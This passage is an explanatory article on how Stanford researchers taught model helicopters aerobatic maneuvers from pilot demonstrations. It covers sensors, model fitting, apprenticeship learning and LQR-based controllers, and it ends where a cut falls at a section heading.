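# Stanford's autonomous helicopter aerobatics learned from pilot demonstrations

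## What the Stanford helicopters flew and what the project had to solve

Between 2004 and 2010 a research group at Stanford University got radio-controlled model helicopters to fly aerobatics by computer. Andrew Ng led the group, and Pieter Abbeel and Adam Coates wrote most of its helicopter papers with him. The computer got much of what it needed from recordings of human pilots flying the same kind of aircraft, an approach that machine-learning researchers call apprenticeship learning. The results came out in this order:

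- 2004: a sustained hover upside down.
- 2006: flips and rolls at low speed, and two versions of a steep circling maneuver, the funnel.
- 2008: tic-tocs, in which the helicopter swings like a metronome, and two airshows that run through eleven or more maneuvers in rapid sequence.
- 2008: landings without engine power.
- 2010: chaos, a tumbling and spinning maneuver that many pilots consider the hardest of all.

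Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported the flips, rolls and funnels in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*. Ben Tse piloted the helicopter and helped with its electronics. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) combined this line of work into a single method and added the chaos maneuver. Their pilot, Garett Oku, also built the helicopters.

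The aircraft were competition models that hobbyists buy as kits. They were about 1.4 meters long, weighed about 5 kilograms, and had a two-stroke engine. The group added roughly half a kilogram of sensors and radio equipment. The only controllers on board were a gyro for the tail and a governor for the engine. A PC on the ground received the sensor readings by radio, estimated the helicopter's position and motion, and sent commands back through a socket on the pilot's transmitter that hobbyists normally use to train beginners. The computer controlled the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch.

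### Four controls and an awkward machine

A helicopter pilot has four controls, and the computer had the same four. Two of them are the cyclic controls, one for left-right and one for front-back. They vary the angle of each main rotor blade as it goes round, so that the blade produces more lift in one part of the circle than in another, and the helicopter rolls or pitches. The collective changes the angle of all the blades together, and with it the main rotor's thrust. In symbols, a blade that has reached angle ψ in its rotation has the pitch angle

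u₄ + u₁ sin ψ + u₂ cos ψ,

where u₁ and u₂ are the cyclic inputs and u₄ is the collective. The remaining control, the rudder (u₃), sets how fast the helicopter should turn about its vertical axis, and the on-board gyro system adjusts the tail rotor to reach that rate. The collective can also go negative. The rotor then blows air toward the top of the helicopter instead of toward its belly, which is what makes upside-down flight possible.

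A helicopter's four control inputs have to govern six kinds of motion, three of position and three of rotation. The main rotor pushes only along its own axis, so a helicopter that has drifted two meters to the left has to tilt right to let the thrust carry it back, then tilt left to stop.

Abbeel and colleagues describe helicopter dynamics as high-dimensional, asymmetric, noisy, nonlinear and non-minimum phase, all of which make control harder. The dynamics are high-dimensional because it takes twelve numbers to describe even a rigid helicopter's position, orientation and motion. They are asymmetric largely because the tail rotor pushes the whole aircraft sideways while it keeps the nose straight. Much of the noise comes from the main rotor, which turns 25 to 30 times a second and shakes the sensors. The dynamics are nonlinear because, for example, the same collective setting gives more lift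 in forward flight than in a hover, where the blades work in air that they have already set moving downward. In a non-minimum phase system, the first reaction to a command can go the wrong way. A helicopter is also unstable, so small errors grow unless they are corrected.

Fixed-wing aircraft are easier in most of these respects, and they are also easier to model. Engineers can predict how most of them will behave from their dimensions and specifications. No textbook model does this accurately for a helicopter, so at least part of the model has to come from flight data. A major reason is that the motion of the air around the rotor strongly affects the helicopter and is hard to measure or model.

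Small helicopters have the advantage of agility. Gavrilets (2003), in his MIT doctoral thesis *Autonomous Aerobatic Maneuvering of Miniature Helicopters*, explained this by scaling. Resistance to rotation falls with the fifth power of size and thrust only with the third, so a helicopter half as long has about a thirty-second of the resistance but an eighth of the thrust. Some models can also produce thrust equal to two or three times their weight, and many can sustain inverted flight, which most full-sized helicopters cannot.

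### What the maneuvers look like

In a forward flip, the helicopter rotates 360 degrees in place, nose over tail. A roll is the same rotation sideways, about the axis from nose to tail. Maintaining height is difficult in both because when the helicopter stands on its nose or lies on its side, the rotor's thrust is horizontal and the aircraft falls. The controller has to regain the lost height a quarter of a rotation later, by applying negative collective while the helicopter is upside down, and must keep the helicopter rotating as it does so.

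The funnel is a fast circle flown sideways, with either the tail or the nose toward the center. The helicopter leans steeply, so part of its thrust supports its weight and part pulls it toward the center. For speed v, radius r and gravity g, the lean angle θ satisfies tan θ = v²/(rg). The tail-in funnel that Abbeel and colleagues reported in 2006 had a radius of 5 meters and a speed of 5.3 meters per second, which gives a lean angle of about 30 degrees. The maneuver is named for the surface like an inverted cone that the helicopter's body sweeps out over a full circle. A faster version, flown backward, is called a hurricane.

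In a tic-toc, the helicopter stands on its tail and rocks quickly back and forth in place. A Stanford University project page compares the motion to a metronome and gives the swing as about 30 degrees. Pitch, thrust, height and sideways drift all affect one another, so it is very hard to work out on paper what path the helicopter should follow.

The airshows combined these with older, standard aerobatic maneuvers. A split-S is a half roll followed immediately by a downward half loop, after which the helicopter flies back the way it came. In a stall turn, or hammerhead, the helicopter climbs steeply until it has almost stopped, swings its nose around and dives back. The routines also included loops, some with a pirouette (a turn about the helicopter's vertical axis), and flips that travel across the field.

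Engine-off landing, or autorotation, is an emergency procedure rather than a stunt. The helicopter glides down while air rushing up through the blades keeps the rotor turning. Near the ground, the pilot pitches the nose up to lose speed, in a maneuver called the flare, and then uses the energy left in the rotor to land softly. If the rotor slows too much on the way down, the helicopter crashes.

The chaos maneuver combines continuous flipping in place with continuous pirouetting, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. Human pilots tend to fall into a rhythm that locks the two rotations together. In a proper chaos, the helicopter's orientation keeps changing smoothly and never seems to repeat.

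### What computers could already fly

Autonomous helicopters could already fly upright fairly well by the time the Stanford group took up aerobatics. Full-sized military helicopters had had autopilots that could follow waypoints and terrain since around 1970. Bagnell and Schneider achieved a sustained autonomous hover with a small helicopter in 2001, and within a few years other groups had small helicopters that could fly accurately close to upright and land using cameras.

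The only substantial precedent in aerobatics was the work of Gavrilets, Eric Feron and others at MIT. Times Higher Education's *Findings* dated the first acrobatic trick by a computer-guided helicopter to 28 November 2001. The trick was a roll in forward flight. A split-S followed in September 2002, after six months of programming and simulator tests, according to MIT News' *MIT's robotic copter performs new stunt*.

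Gavrilets had started by recording a pilot, who mostly held a stick still or moved it in a straight ramp lasting 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The helicopter's attitude appeared to trigger each change. Gavrilets turned this pattern into a script. For the axial roll, the computer commands a roll rate that climbs to 165 degrees per second in 0.3 seconds, stays there until the helicopter has turned through 310 degrees, and drops to zero over the next 0.2 seconds. The collective follows the cosine of the angle between the rotor's axis and the vertical, so thrust is normal when the helicopter is upright, zero when it is on its side, and negative, within a limit, when it is inverted. Similar scripts produced the split-S and the stall turn, and a routine around a figure-eight course combined the maneuvers.

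The MIT group also learned from a pilot, but through a human engineer, who read the plots, picked out the ramps and trigger angles, and wrote them down for each maneuver. His controllers tracked rotation rates during the maneuver but did not control the helicopter's path through space. That was tolerable because the helicopter entered each maneuver in level flight, at 12 or 15 meters per second, and had two seconds to settle afterwards. In one split-S it lost 30 meters of height.

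In 2006, the Stanford helicopter flew flips and rolls at low speed, roughly in one place, and repeated them without pausing, so the controller had to correct errors in the middle of a flip. Gavrilets had thought that following a full aerobatic trajectory with linear control methods would be difficult or impossible, in part because a helicopter on its side cannot hold its height whatever the controller does. The Stanford controllers followed such trajectories using a different linear approximation of the nonlinear dynamics at each moment of the maneuver.

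Abbeel and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they could teach a helicopter a new maneuver in less than an hour. That figure can't be fairly compared with MIT's six months, because it doesn't include the years of work on the method, and MIT was working on one of the first such maneuvers anybody had attempted.

### Reward, model and controller

The Stanford group treated aerobatics as a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time so as to collect as much reward as possible. The *state* is the helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. An *action* is a setting of the four controls. The *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the present state and action, or more exactly gives a probability for each possible next state, since wind and other disturbances get in the way. The *reward function* R scores each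 state and action. A *controller*, or policy, is a rule π that picks an action for every state at every time step, and the best controller is the one that maximizes the expected total

E[ R(s₀, u₀) + R(s₁, u₁) + … + R(s_H, u_H) | π ],

where s and u are the state and action at each step and H is the last step of interest. Engineers often turn the sign round and speak of minimizing a cost, which comes to the same thing.

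For example, a simple reward function for hovering might be minus the squared distance from the chosen spot, minus one tenth of the squared stick movement. The one tenth is a reward weight. Raising it makes the best controller move the sticks more gently but lets the helicopter drift further, and lowering it does the opposite. The real reward functions had many more terms, and poorly chosen weights could produce a controller that flew badly or was unsafe to fly at all.

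Apprenticeship learning is learning to perform a task from an expert's demonstrations. The term covers both methods that copy the expert's path and methods that use the expert's flights only to learn how the machine responds to its controls. The approach is appealing for helicopters because good pilots can already fly these maneuvers, although nobody can write down accurate equations for what they are doing.

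Inverse reinforcement learning is narrower than apprenticeship learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that scores well, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behavior, assumes the person is pursuing some reward, and tries to infer it. Driving is the usual example, since most people can drive but few could say exactly how they weigh speed against the distance to the next car. The inferred reward is never unique, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning," is therefore designed to perform about as well as the expert, but isn't guaranteed to recover the expert's actual reward. Readers easily take the two terms in the title for synonyms.

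### Three uses for one recording

A recorded flight lists the helicopter's states and the pilot's control inputs from moment to moment, and it can supply a target path. Anyone who specifies a flip by hand needs a path that looks like a flip and that this particular helicopter can physically fly. Checking that the helicopter can fly it takes an accurate model in the attitudes where models are worst. A pilot who flies a flip provides a flyable path without equations, though it includes the pilot's mistakes.

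The same recording can supply a model of the machine, because it pairs every control input with the acceleration that followed. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the pilot flew well. The recording can also supply a reward, or at least evidence about one, because it shows how much error the pilot accepted to keep the controls smooth. If the computer's flights look different from the pilot's, its reward weights are probably wrong.

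In 2006 the researchers used the pilot's flights to build the model and to guide their choice of reward weights, but they wrote the target trajectories by hand. In the final method they used the flights for both the target and the model, and chose the reward function by hand. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions then worked, which they attributed to the target being so close to something the helicopter could actually fly.

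The distinction between target and reward is slightly blurred, because a reward function that penalizes distance from a target includes that target. The 2010 paper presents its trajectory algorithm under the heading of learning a reward function, but elsewhere contrasts it with inverse reinforcement learning, which it says extracts a reward "rather than a trajectory".

### The procedure in its final form

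The steps below follow the 2010 paper, with its second and third stages split up.

1. Record about 20 minutes of flight in which the pilot makes abrupt stick movements, and fit a baseline model to the data. The same model serves for every later maneuver.
2. Have the pilot fly the new maneuver about ten times, and keep the better flights, typically five.
3. Infer from these the trajectory that the pilot was trying to fly, and make it the target.
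4. Line the same flights up in time and fit a more accurate model to each moment of the maneuver.
5. Choose a reward function that penalizes departures from the target.
6. Compute a controller on the ground with a nonlinear version of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory. This also gives an estimate, for each moment, of the cost still to come.
7. Fly the maneuver, recomputing the controller 20 times a second over the next two seconds of flight.
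8. If the result isn't good enough, add the new flight data to the model and go back to step 6.

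## Collecting flight data and fitting a model of the helicopter

To fit a dynamics model, the Stanford group needed to record the helicopter's motion and control inputs accurately many times a second, even while it was upside down.

### Measuring the state

An inertial unit on the helicopter took readings 333 times a second. It contained accelerometers, gyros that measure rates of rotation, and magnetometers that sense the direction of the earth's magnetic field. A unit like this follows fast changes well, but it can't measure position directly. Position has to be calculated by adding up the accelerations twice, so small errors accumulate.

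For upright flight, the group used a GPS receiver that measured the helicopter's position ten times a second to within about 2 centimeters. The receiver works that well only while its antenna has a clear view of the sky, and halfway through a flip the antenna points at the ground. For the 2006 flips and rolls, Abbeel and colleagues first built a cluster of four GPS receivers to measure velocity, and later switched to cameras on the ground.

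The cameras' positions and directions were known, so the helicopter's place in one camera's image fixed a line on which it had to lie, and the lines from two or more cameras met at its position. This method worked in any attitude but was much coarser than GPS. At a distance of 40 meters, the position estimates were accurate to about 25 centimeters, and they arrived only five times a second. In the tail-in funnel of 2006, the helicopter would travel about a meter between estimates.

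A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements, combined the two streams on the ground PC. It estimated 22 numbers covering position, orientation, velocity, rotation, the accelerations, and the gyros' biases. At each step, it predicted the next state by assuming that the accelerations stayed roughly constant, then moved the prediction toward the new readings. A gyro's bias is the false rotation it shows when it is still. An uncorrected bias of one degree per second would put the orientation off by 60 degrees after a minute. The group's published flight logs begin with at least ten motionless seconds on the ground, partly to measure these biases.

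The filter's noise settings determine how far it moves its estimate. They describe how quickly the accelerations tend to change and how unreliable each sensor is. The estimated position drifts if the cameras get too little weight and jumps at every new image if they get too much. The group first set these numbers by hand, with reasonable results, and then learned them from flight recordings using expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating the states with the current settings and adjusting the settings to fit the resulting errors. According to Abbeel and colleagues, the learned settings worked significantly better, especially when the helicopter was rotating fast. This mattered for control as well as for modeling, because in simulator tests the controllers suffered most from noise in the state estimates and from the delay caused by filtering the rotor's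 vibration out of the readings.

The controls were easier to record. The transmitter sent the computer's commands while the safety pilot held down the switch, and the pilot's own otherwise. A second receiver on the ground picked up whatever the transmitter sent, so the group could log it. The computer also lengthened the pulses on one channel by about 0.05 milliseconds so that the group could tell from the log who had been in control. The change was too small to affect how the helicopter flew.

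### What the pilot flew

Flight data show a control's effect only if the pilot moves that control, and in a good hover the pilot barely moves the sticks. The pilot therefore flew frequency sweeps, moving a stick back and forth at varying speeds, and step inputs, moving a stick abruptly to a new position.

The group fitted the model for the 2006 flips and rolls to data from five minutes of sweeps on all four controls. The helicopter stayed upright throughout because the sensors were much less accurate when it was inverted. For the funnels, the group added recordings of the pilot flying that maneuver. For the later baseline model, the pilot flew step inputs on each stick, which reduced the amount of flying needed. The group logged states and controls 100 times a second, so the 20 minutes of flight gave 120,000 rows of data, although neighboring rows are nearly identical.

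A computer can learn about upside-down flight from upright flight because of the frame of reference the group used for the model.

### Six equations in the helicopter's own frame

The model uses axes attached to the helicopter, pointing forward, right and down through its belly. Relative to these axes, the air and the rotor push on the helicopter in the same way whether it is upright or inverted, and anywhere on the field. Only gravity changes direction, and its direction is known exactly once the orientation is known. The model can therefore add gravity separately and doesn't need position or orientation anywhere else.

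Let U, V and W be the velocities forward, to the right and down, and let p, q and r be the rates of roll, pitch and yaw. The controls are u₁ and u₂ (cyclic), u₃ (rudder) and u₄ (collective). In its 2010 form, with some symbols changed for clarity, the model gives the accelerations as:

- Forward: dU/dt = Vr − Wq + A₁U + g₁ + ε₁
- Right: dV/dt = Wp − Ur + A₂V + g₂ + D₀ + ε₂
- Down: dW/dt = Uq − Vp + A₃W + g₃ + C₄u₄ + D₄ + ε₃
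- Roll: dp/dt = qr(I₂ − I₃)/I₁ + B₁p + C₁u₁ + D₁ + ε₄
- Pitch: dq/dt = pr(I₃ − I₁)/I₂ + B₂q + C₂u₂ + D₂ + ε₅
- Yaw: dr/dt = pq(I₁ − I₂)/I₃ + B₃r + C₃u₃ + D₃ + ε₆

The products at the start of the first three equations, such as Vr − Wq, appear because the axes turn with the helicopter. Suppose the helicopter is flying forward and its nose swings to the right without any force acting on it. It keeps moving in the same direction over the ground, but that direction is now to the left of its nose. The term −Ur is the resulting rate of change in its sideways velocity.

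The A terms are drag, which slows the helicopter in proportion to its speed. The g terms are the components of gravity along the three axes. In level flight g₁ and g₂ are zero and g₃ is 9.81 meters per second squared, and in inverted flight g₃ is −9.81. C₄u₄ is the main rotor's thrust, which appears only in the third equation because the rotor pushes only along its own axis. D₀ is the constant sideways push from the tail rotor, and D₄ accounts for any vertical acceleration that remains when the collective is at zero.

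In the rotation equations, the fractions describe how rotation about two axes produces rotation about the third when the moments of inertia, I₁, I₂ and I₃, differ. The B terms damp the rotation, the C terms are the effects of the controls, and the D terms are constant offsets. If the pilot moves the cyclic stick to one side and holds it there, the roll rate rises until B₁p cancels C₁u₁ and then stays steady. Each ε is random noise representing wind and everything else the equations leave out.

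The coefficients A₁, A₃ and B₁ describe how quickly forward speed, vertical speed and roll rate decay. In a version the group fitted for engine-off landings, A₁ was −0.05, A₃ was −1.42 and B₁ was −5.74. With no other forces acting, forward speed would therefore take about 20 seconds to fall to a third of its value, vertical speed about 0.7 seconds, and roll rate less than 0.2 seconds.

The group left the inertia fractions out of its experiments because extensive attempts to include them hadn't made simulations any more accurate. In 2010 the researchers suggested that this might be because the fast-spinning rotor dominates the helicopter's resistance to rotation. Without the inertia fractions, there are fifteen coefficients to find. To compute a flight, a simulator calculates the accelerations, adds them to the velocities and rotation rates, and uses those to update the position and orientation.

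The 2006 version had a few extra terms. One accounted for the increase in lift at higher speeds, which Abbeel and colleagues found important for the funnels. Another accounted for the collective's effect on pitch, which arose because the sensors had moved the center of gravity behind the center of the rotor's thrust. They chose which terms to keep by testing how accurately different versions simulated two seconds of flight.

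All these equations are considerably simplified. They make drag proportional to speed, while most physical models make it proportional to the square of speed. The 2010 version assumes that each control affects only one axis, always by the same amount, although the group knew this wasn't true. The equations also ignore the delays in the small motors that move the blades and the gyro system's own corrections to the tail. Even so, the model was accurate enough to design good controllers for hovering in either attitude, forward flight and funnels.

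### Fitting the coefficients

The simplest way to fit the coefficients is least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured accelerations. Each coefficient is either a multiplier or a constant term in the equations, so this is ordinary linear regression, which a computer can solve directly.

Here is an invented log of four moments near a hover, with the helicopter level and not rotating:

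| Collective u₄ | Downward speed W (m/s) | Downward acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −2.8 |

The third equation reduces to dW/dt = A₃W + 9.81 + C₄u₄ + D₄. The invented log pairs each collective setting with each speed, so regression gives the same answer as comparing averages. The average acceleration is 2.05 at a collective of 0.4 and −1.95 at 0.6. It changes by −4 when the collective rises by 0.2, so C₄ = −20. The minus sign means that more collective pushes the helicopter up. In the same way, the average is −0.95 when the helicopter is sinking and 1.05 when it is climbing, so A₃ = −1. The overall average of 0.05, at an average collective of 0.5, then gives D₄ = 0.24. With these values, every prediction is off by 0.15, either too high or too low. The average squared error, 0.0225, is used as the variance of the noise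 term ε₃.

Suppose the pilot had held a perfect hover instead. Every row would be 0.5, 0 and 0, and any C₄ and D₄ for which 0.5C₄ + D₄ = −9.81 would fit the data perfectly. One such pair, C₄ = 0 and D₄ = −9.81, describes a helicopter that stays up by itself and doesn't respond to the collective. A controller designed for that helicopter would be useless, and more perfect hovering wouldn't improve the model. The sweeps and steps prevent this problem by varying the collective.

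Least squares measures the model's error at each moment separately, but a controller needs predictions of where the helicopter will be seconds later. For example, changing A₃ in the fitted model above from −1 to −0.8 gives a second model. If the pilot raises the collective by 0.1 from a hover, the two models' predicted speeds differ by only 0.002 meters per second after a tenth of a second, but their predicted heights differ by 1.4 meters after five seconds.

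Abbeel, Varun Ganapathi and Ng had therefore proposed a different criterion in 2006. They started a simulation from a recorded state, ran it with the pilot's recorded controls for several seconds without correcting it, and measured how far the simulated helicopter ended up from the real one. A numerical search adjusted the coefficients to reduce this error. The search takes more computation than regression, because every coefficient affects the result through hundreds of successive steps, but it is manageable with so few coefficients.

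CIFER (Comprehensive Identification from Frequency Responses) is the industry-standard software for fitting helicopter models. It fits a model to the helicopter's response to control movements at different frequencies and gives less weight to frequencies where the data look noisy. It applies only to linear models, which are accurate near one flight condition, such as a hover or steady forward flight. A flip passes through every pitch angle, and the direction of gravity in the helicopter's frame is not a linear function of that angle.

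Abbeel and colleagues report that fitting for simulation accuracy did as well as CIFER on linear models of their helicopters and also works on nonlinear ones. This method typically gave larger coefficients than least squares, possibly because noise in the measured speeds and rotation rates pulls least-squares coefficients toward zero. The resulting models led to better control in some experiments, but least squares was often good enough. For this helicopter, the fitting criterion seems to have mattered less than the data and the form of the equations.

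### Collecting more data without exploring

A few minutes of piloted flight cover only a small part of what a helicopter can do. A controller computed from a model fitted to that data may fly the helicopter into situations the pilot never recorded, where the model is wrong.

The best-known approach in reinforcement learning at the time was deliberate exploration. The E³ algorithm (for "explicit explore or exploit") of Kearns and Singh sends the system toward states that the model doesn't yet predict well, and pursues reward only once the model is accurate enough. Kearns and Singh proved that it reaches near-optimal performance in a reasonable number of steps. But an exploration policy isn't designed to fly well, and some of the states a helicopter hasn't explored are crashes. The group already knew this danger from its first crash. In a footnote to *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning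 in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) report that the crash happened while a human pilot was moving the sticks through their extreme ranges to collect data, and that the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

Their alternative never explores deliberately:

1. Record a teacher performing the task.
2. Fit a model to all the data so far, and compute the best controller for that model.
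3. Fly this controller. If it does about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise add the new data and return to step 2.

Every test flight is an honest attempt at the task. Engineers had long done something similar by hand, adjusting a simulator whenever a controller worked in it but failed in reality. Abbeel and Ng proved conditions under which the procedure must succeed. For any tolerance α and any acceptable probability of failure δ, given enough demonstrations and enough test flights per round, the loop ends with a controller for which

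score(controller) ≥ score(teacher) − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds it needs is at most polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, the length of the task and the size of the problem. "Size" here means the number of states and actions if these are finite. For systems with continuous states, it means the number of state and control variables and the size of the coefficients.

The proof shows that only a limited number of tests can fail. Suppose the new controller flies much worse than the teacher. It was the best controller according to the model, so its predicted performance must have been at least as good as the teacher's. The prediction for the teacher is accurate, because the model has plenty of the teacher's data. The prediction for the new controller must therefore have been too high, which can only happen if that controller visits states where the model is inaccurate. The failed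 flight supplies data from those states, and this can happen only so many times before the model is accurate everywhere that matters.

The paper's bound is polynomial, but it can still be enormous. In a toy problem with ten states, two actions and ten time steps, the formula requires more than ten trillion demonstrations to get within about a tenth of the maximum score with 90 percent confidence. On the real helicopter, the group had never needed more than three rounds by 2006. The initial model was good enough for the flips and rolls, and the funnels took two rounds of improvement. The theorem gives a reason to expect the loop to work, but doesn't explain why so few rounds were enough.

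It also assumes that some setting of the coefficients describes the real system exactly, apart from random noise. The proof needs this to show that the model stays accurate for the teacher's flights as other data are added. If such coefficients exist, all the data support them, and the teacher's recordings soon favor them by a margin that later data are very unlikely to overturn. Otherwise, the best coefficients can differ from flight to flight. For instance, if drag equals 0.02 times the square of the speed but the model treats it as proportional to speed, the best coefficient is 0.04 at 2 meters per second and 0.2 at 10. A model fitted mostly to fast flights will then be inaccurate for slow ones. Abbeel and colleagues conceded in 2010 that the assumption was "highly unlikely to hold" for their helicopter, but said that the procedure had worked very well anyway.

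Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a version that doesn't need the assumption. In each round, half of the new data comes from the latest controller and half from a fixed source of good examples, such as an expert. The expert's share therefore never shrinks, and the fitting can't sacrifice the states that matter to the expert. For the best controller found, and any rival controller, they proved that

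cost(found) ≤ cost(rival) + e₁ + c·k·(e₂ + e₃).

Here e₁ measures how far the computed controllers fall short of the best ones for their models, e₂ is the error of the best available model on all the data collected, and e₃ is a learning error that shrinks to zero over the rounds. The factor c is large if the rival often visits situations that are rare in the fixed source, and k depends on the range of costs and how far into the future they are counted. If the equations can describe the system exactly, e₂ is zero. Otherwise the guarantee weakens in proportion to e₂. So after enough rounds, either the controller is nearly as good as any that stays close to the expert's flights, or no model of this form fits the data and the engineer needs better equations.

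Ross and Bagnell tested this on the simulated helicopter from the 2005 work, with hovering and a nose-in funnel. In one hovering test they delayed the controls by a step, so no model based on the current state alone could be exact. The 2005 procedure improved its first controller and then stopped getting better, but Ross and Bagnell's method kept improving. In the hovering tests it eventually beat the expert, which here was a controller computed from the simulator's true equations.

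The comparison somewhat favors the newer method because it received new expert data in each of its 50 or 100 rounds. On a real helicopter, a pilot would have to keep coming back to fly. The Stanford group stopped after at most three rounds, so the pilot's flights remained a substantial part of the data, which may be one reason the older procedure didn't have problems.

### Where the model fails

Abbeel and colleagues found that even with better coefficients, the model's predictions of vertical acceleration in aggressive aerobatics were off by up to 3g, three times the acceleration of gravity. An error that large is equivalent to leaving out the main rotor's full thrust, and over half a second it would put the predicted height off by almost 4 meters. During the first 40 seconds of one airshow, the errors were typically between 1g and 2g.

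More complicated equations might have removed some of this error, but the researchers thought the main problem was that the model's state was incomplete. It consists of the twelve numbers that describe a rigid helicopter, plus the rotor's speed for engine-off flight. It leaves out the bending and flapping of the blades and the motion of the surrounding air, which the rotor has been stirring up for the past few seconds. Two helicopters can match in all twelve numbers and have the same stick positions, yet accelerate differently because one is flying in still air and the other is falling through its own downwash. A model with only those inputs can't predict both accelerations correctly, and when fitted to data from both, it predicts something in between.

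The Stanford group kept the same equations but fitted separate coefficients to each moment of a maneuver, reasoning that the air behaves in much the same way each time the helicopter reaches the same point. A standard way to account for the air's motion is to add past states and controls to the model, since these determine what the air is doing now. This requires choosing how far back to look, and there may be too little data to fit the extra coefficients in the rarer parts of a maneuver.

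## Computing a controller that follows a target trajectory

To repeat a pilot's trick, a controller has to keep comparing the helicopter's actual state with the intended one and act on the difference. The simplest method, playing back a recording of the pilot's stick movements, never works, according to Bagnell and Feng (2010) in *Differential Dynamic Programming and Neighboring Optimal Control*. Random disturbances push the helicopter off the pilot's path, and the recorded movements don't correct for them.

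How strongly the controller should act depends on the model and the reward function. The Stanford group computed this with extensions of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). In this setting, minimizing a cost is easier to discuss than maximizing a reward.

### The linear quadratic regulator

LQR applies when the next state is a linear function of the present state and controls, and the cost is quadratic. The smallest example has one state s, say the distance in meters from a chosen spot, and one control u that moves the vehicle:

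next s = s + u, with a cost of s² + u² at each step.

Returning to the spot in a single step (u = −s) takes a large control movement, but doing nothing lets the error add to the cost at every later step. Working backward from the last step gives the best compromise.

At the last step there is no future to improve, so the best control is zero and the cost is s². One step earlier, the controller has to minimize s² + u² + (s + u)², where the last term is the cost of the state it leaves behind. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −0.5s, and a total cost of 1.5s². More generally, if the cost from the next step onward is p times the square of the next state, then

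best u = −[p/(1 + p)]s, and new p = 1 + p/(1 + p).

Repeating this calculation gives:

| Steps left after this one | Cost coefficient p | Share of the error corrected now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.615 | 0.615 |
| Many | 1.618 | 0.618 |

The steady value of p satisfies p² = p + 1, which gives 1.618. Engineers use the term cost-to-go for ps², the total cost from now to the end if the controller acts optimally. The feedback gain, 0.618, is the share of the error corrected at each step. Starting from an error of 10 meters, this controller reduces it to 3.8 meters, then 1.5, then 0.6, at a total cost of about 162, compared with 200 for correcting the whole error in one step.

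If the penalty on control effort is ten times as large, so that the cost of each step is s² + 10u², the same calculation gives a cost-to-go coefficient of 3.70 and a gain of 0.27. The controller then returns to the target more slowly and moves the control less.

For a helicopter, s is a list of numbers, u contains the four controls, and matrices replace the coefficients. The dynamics at step t are sₜ₊₁ = Aₜsₜ + Bₜuₜ, and the cost is sᵀQs + uᵀRu, where Q and R hold the weights on the errors and the controls. If the cost-to-go at the next step is sᵀPₜ₊₁s, then the best control is uₜ = −Kₜsₜ, with

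Kₜ = (R + BₜᵀPₜ₊₁Bₜ)⁻¹ BₜᵀPₜ₊₁Aₜ

Pₜ = Q + KₜᵀRKₜ + (Aₜ − BₜKₜ)ᵀPₜ₊₁(Aₜ − BₜKₜ).

With every matrix set to 1, these reduce to the formulas above. A and B can change between steps, which matters for aerobatics. The result is still a linear rule at each step, and the computer finds all the rules in one backward pass.

In *MachineLearning-Lecture19*, a lecture to Stanford students, Ng points out an unusual property of LQR, which is that random disturbances averaging zero increase the expected cost but don't change the best controller. In the small example, a disturbance with variance σ² adds pσ² to the expected cost for every choice of u, so the best u stays the same. Almost any change to the linear dynamics or the quadratic cost destroys this property. In the group's more realistic simulator, random accelerations of the size estimated from flight data still had little effect on performance.

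### From holding a position to following a path

The controller in the example drives the state to zero. Following a target trajectory requires replacing the state with the error e = s − s*, where s* is the target state at that moment. If the target moves forward by 1 meter per step, a control of u* = 1 keeps the vehicle on it. The error then follows the same equation as before, with u − u* as the control, so the best rule is u = 1 − 0.618e.

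This works neatly when some sequence of controls can produce the target. *Autonomous Robotics* (Gupta, 2024), a set of course slides that uses the Stanford helicopter as an example, explains that LQR can also handle an infeasible target, but the error equation then contains an offset. Because of the offset, even a helicopter exactly on target will be off it a moment later. A flip at perfectly constant height is infeasible because the helicopter always falls while its nose points straight down.

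### Solving a nonlinear problem with repeated LQR

Helicopter dynamics are nonlinear. If the rotor produces thrust T and the helicopter tilts by an angle θ, the sideways push is T sin θ. Near level flight, one more degree of tilt adds about 0.017T. At 60 degrees of tilt it adds half as much, and at 90 degrees almost nothing. A linear approximation is therefore accurate only near the attitude at which the computer calculated it.

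Gauss-Newton LQR deals with this by improving the approximation and the controller in turn:

1. Fly the current controller in the simulator and record the trajectory. In the first round, use the target trajectory instead.
2. Make a linear approximation of the dynamics around each point of that trajectory.
3. Solve the resulting LQR problem to get a new controller.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the controller no longer changes.

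Ng illustrates this with a 90-degree turn. A poor first controller takes the turn too wide but is still roughly in the right place at each moment. Linear approximations along the wide turn are good enough to produce a better controller. The new controller's path is closer to the target, so the next approximations are better too. The group's cost function was already quadratic, so only the dynamics needed approximating.

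The 2006 and 2008 papers call this method differential dynamic programming (DDP), but Abbeel and colleagues explained in 2010 that they had always used Gauss-Newton LQR, also known as iterative LQR. According to course slides from Stanford's Autonomous Systems Lab, iterative LQR approximates the dynamics and the cost and then solves the resulting problem. DDP instead makes a quadratic approximation of the cost-to-go equation itself, which adds a term for the curvature of the dynamics that iterative LQR leaves out.

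### Changes that made it work on the helicopter

The basic method produced controllers that were unstable on the real helicopter. Several changes to the state and the cost function fixed this, most of them made to correct a specific failure.

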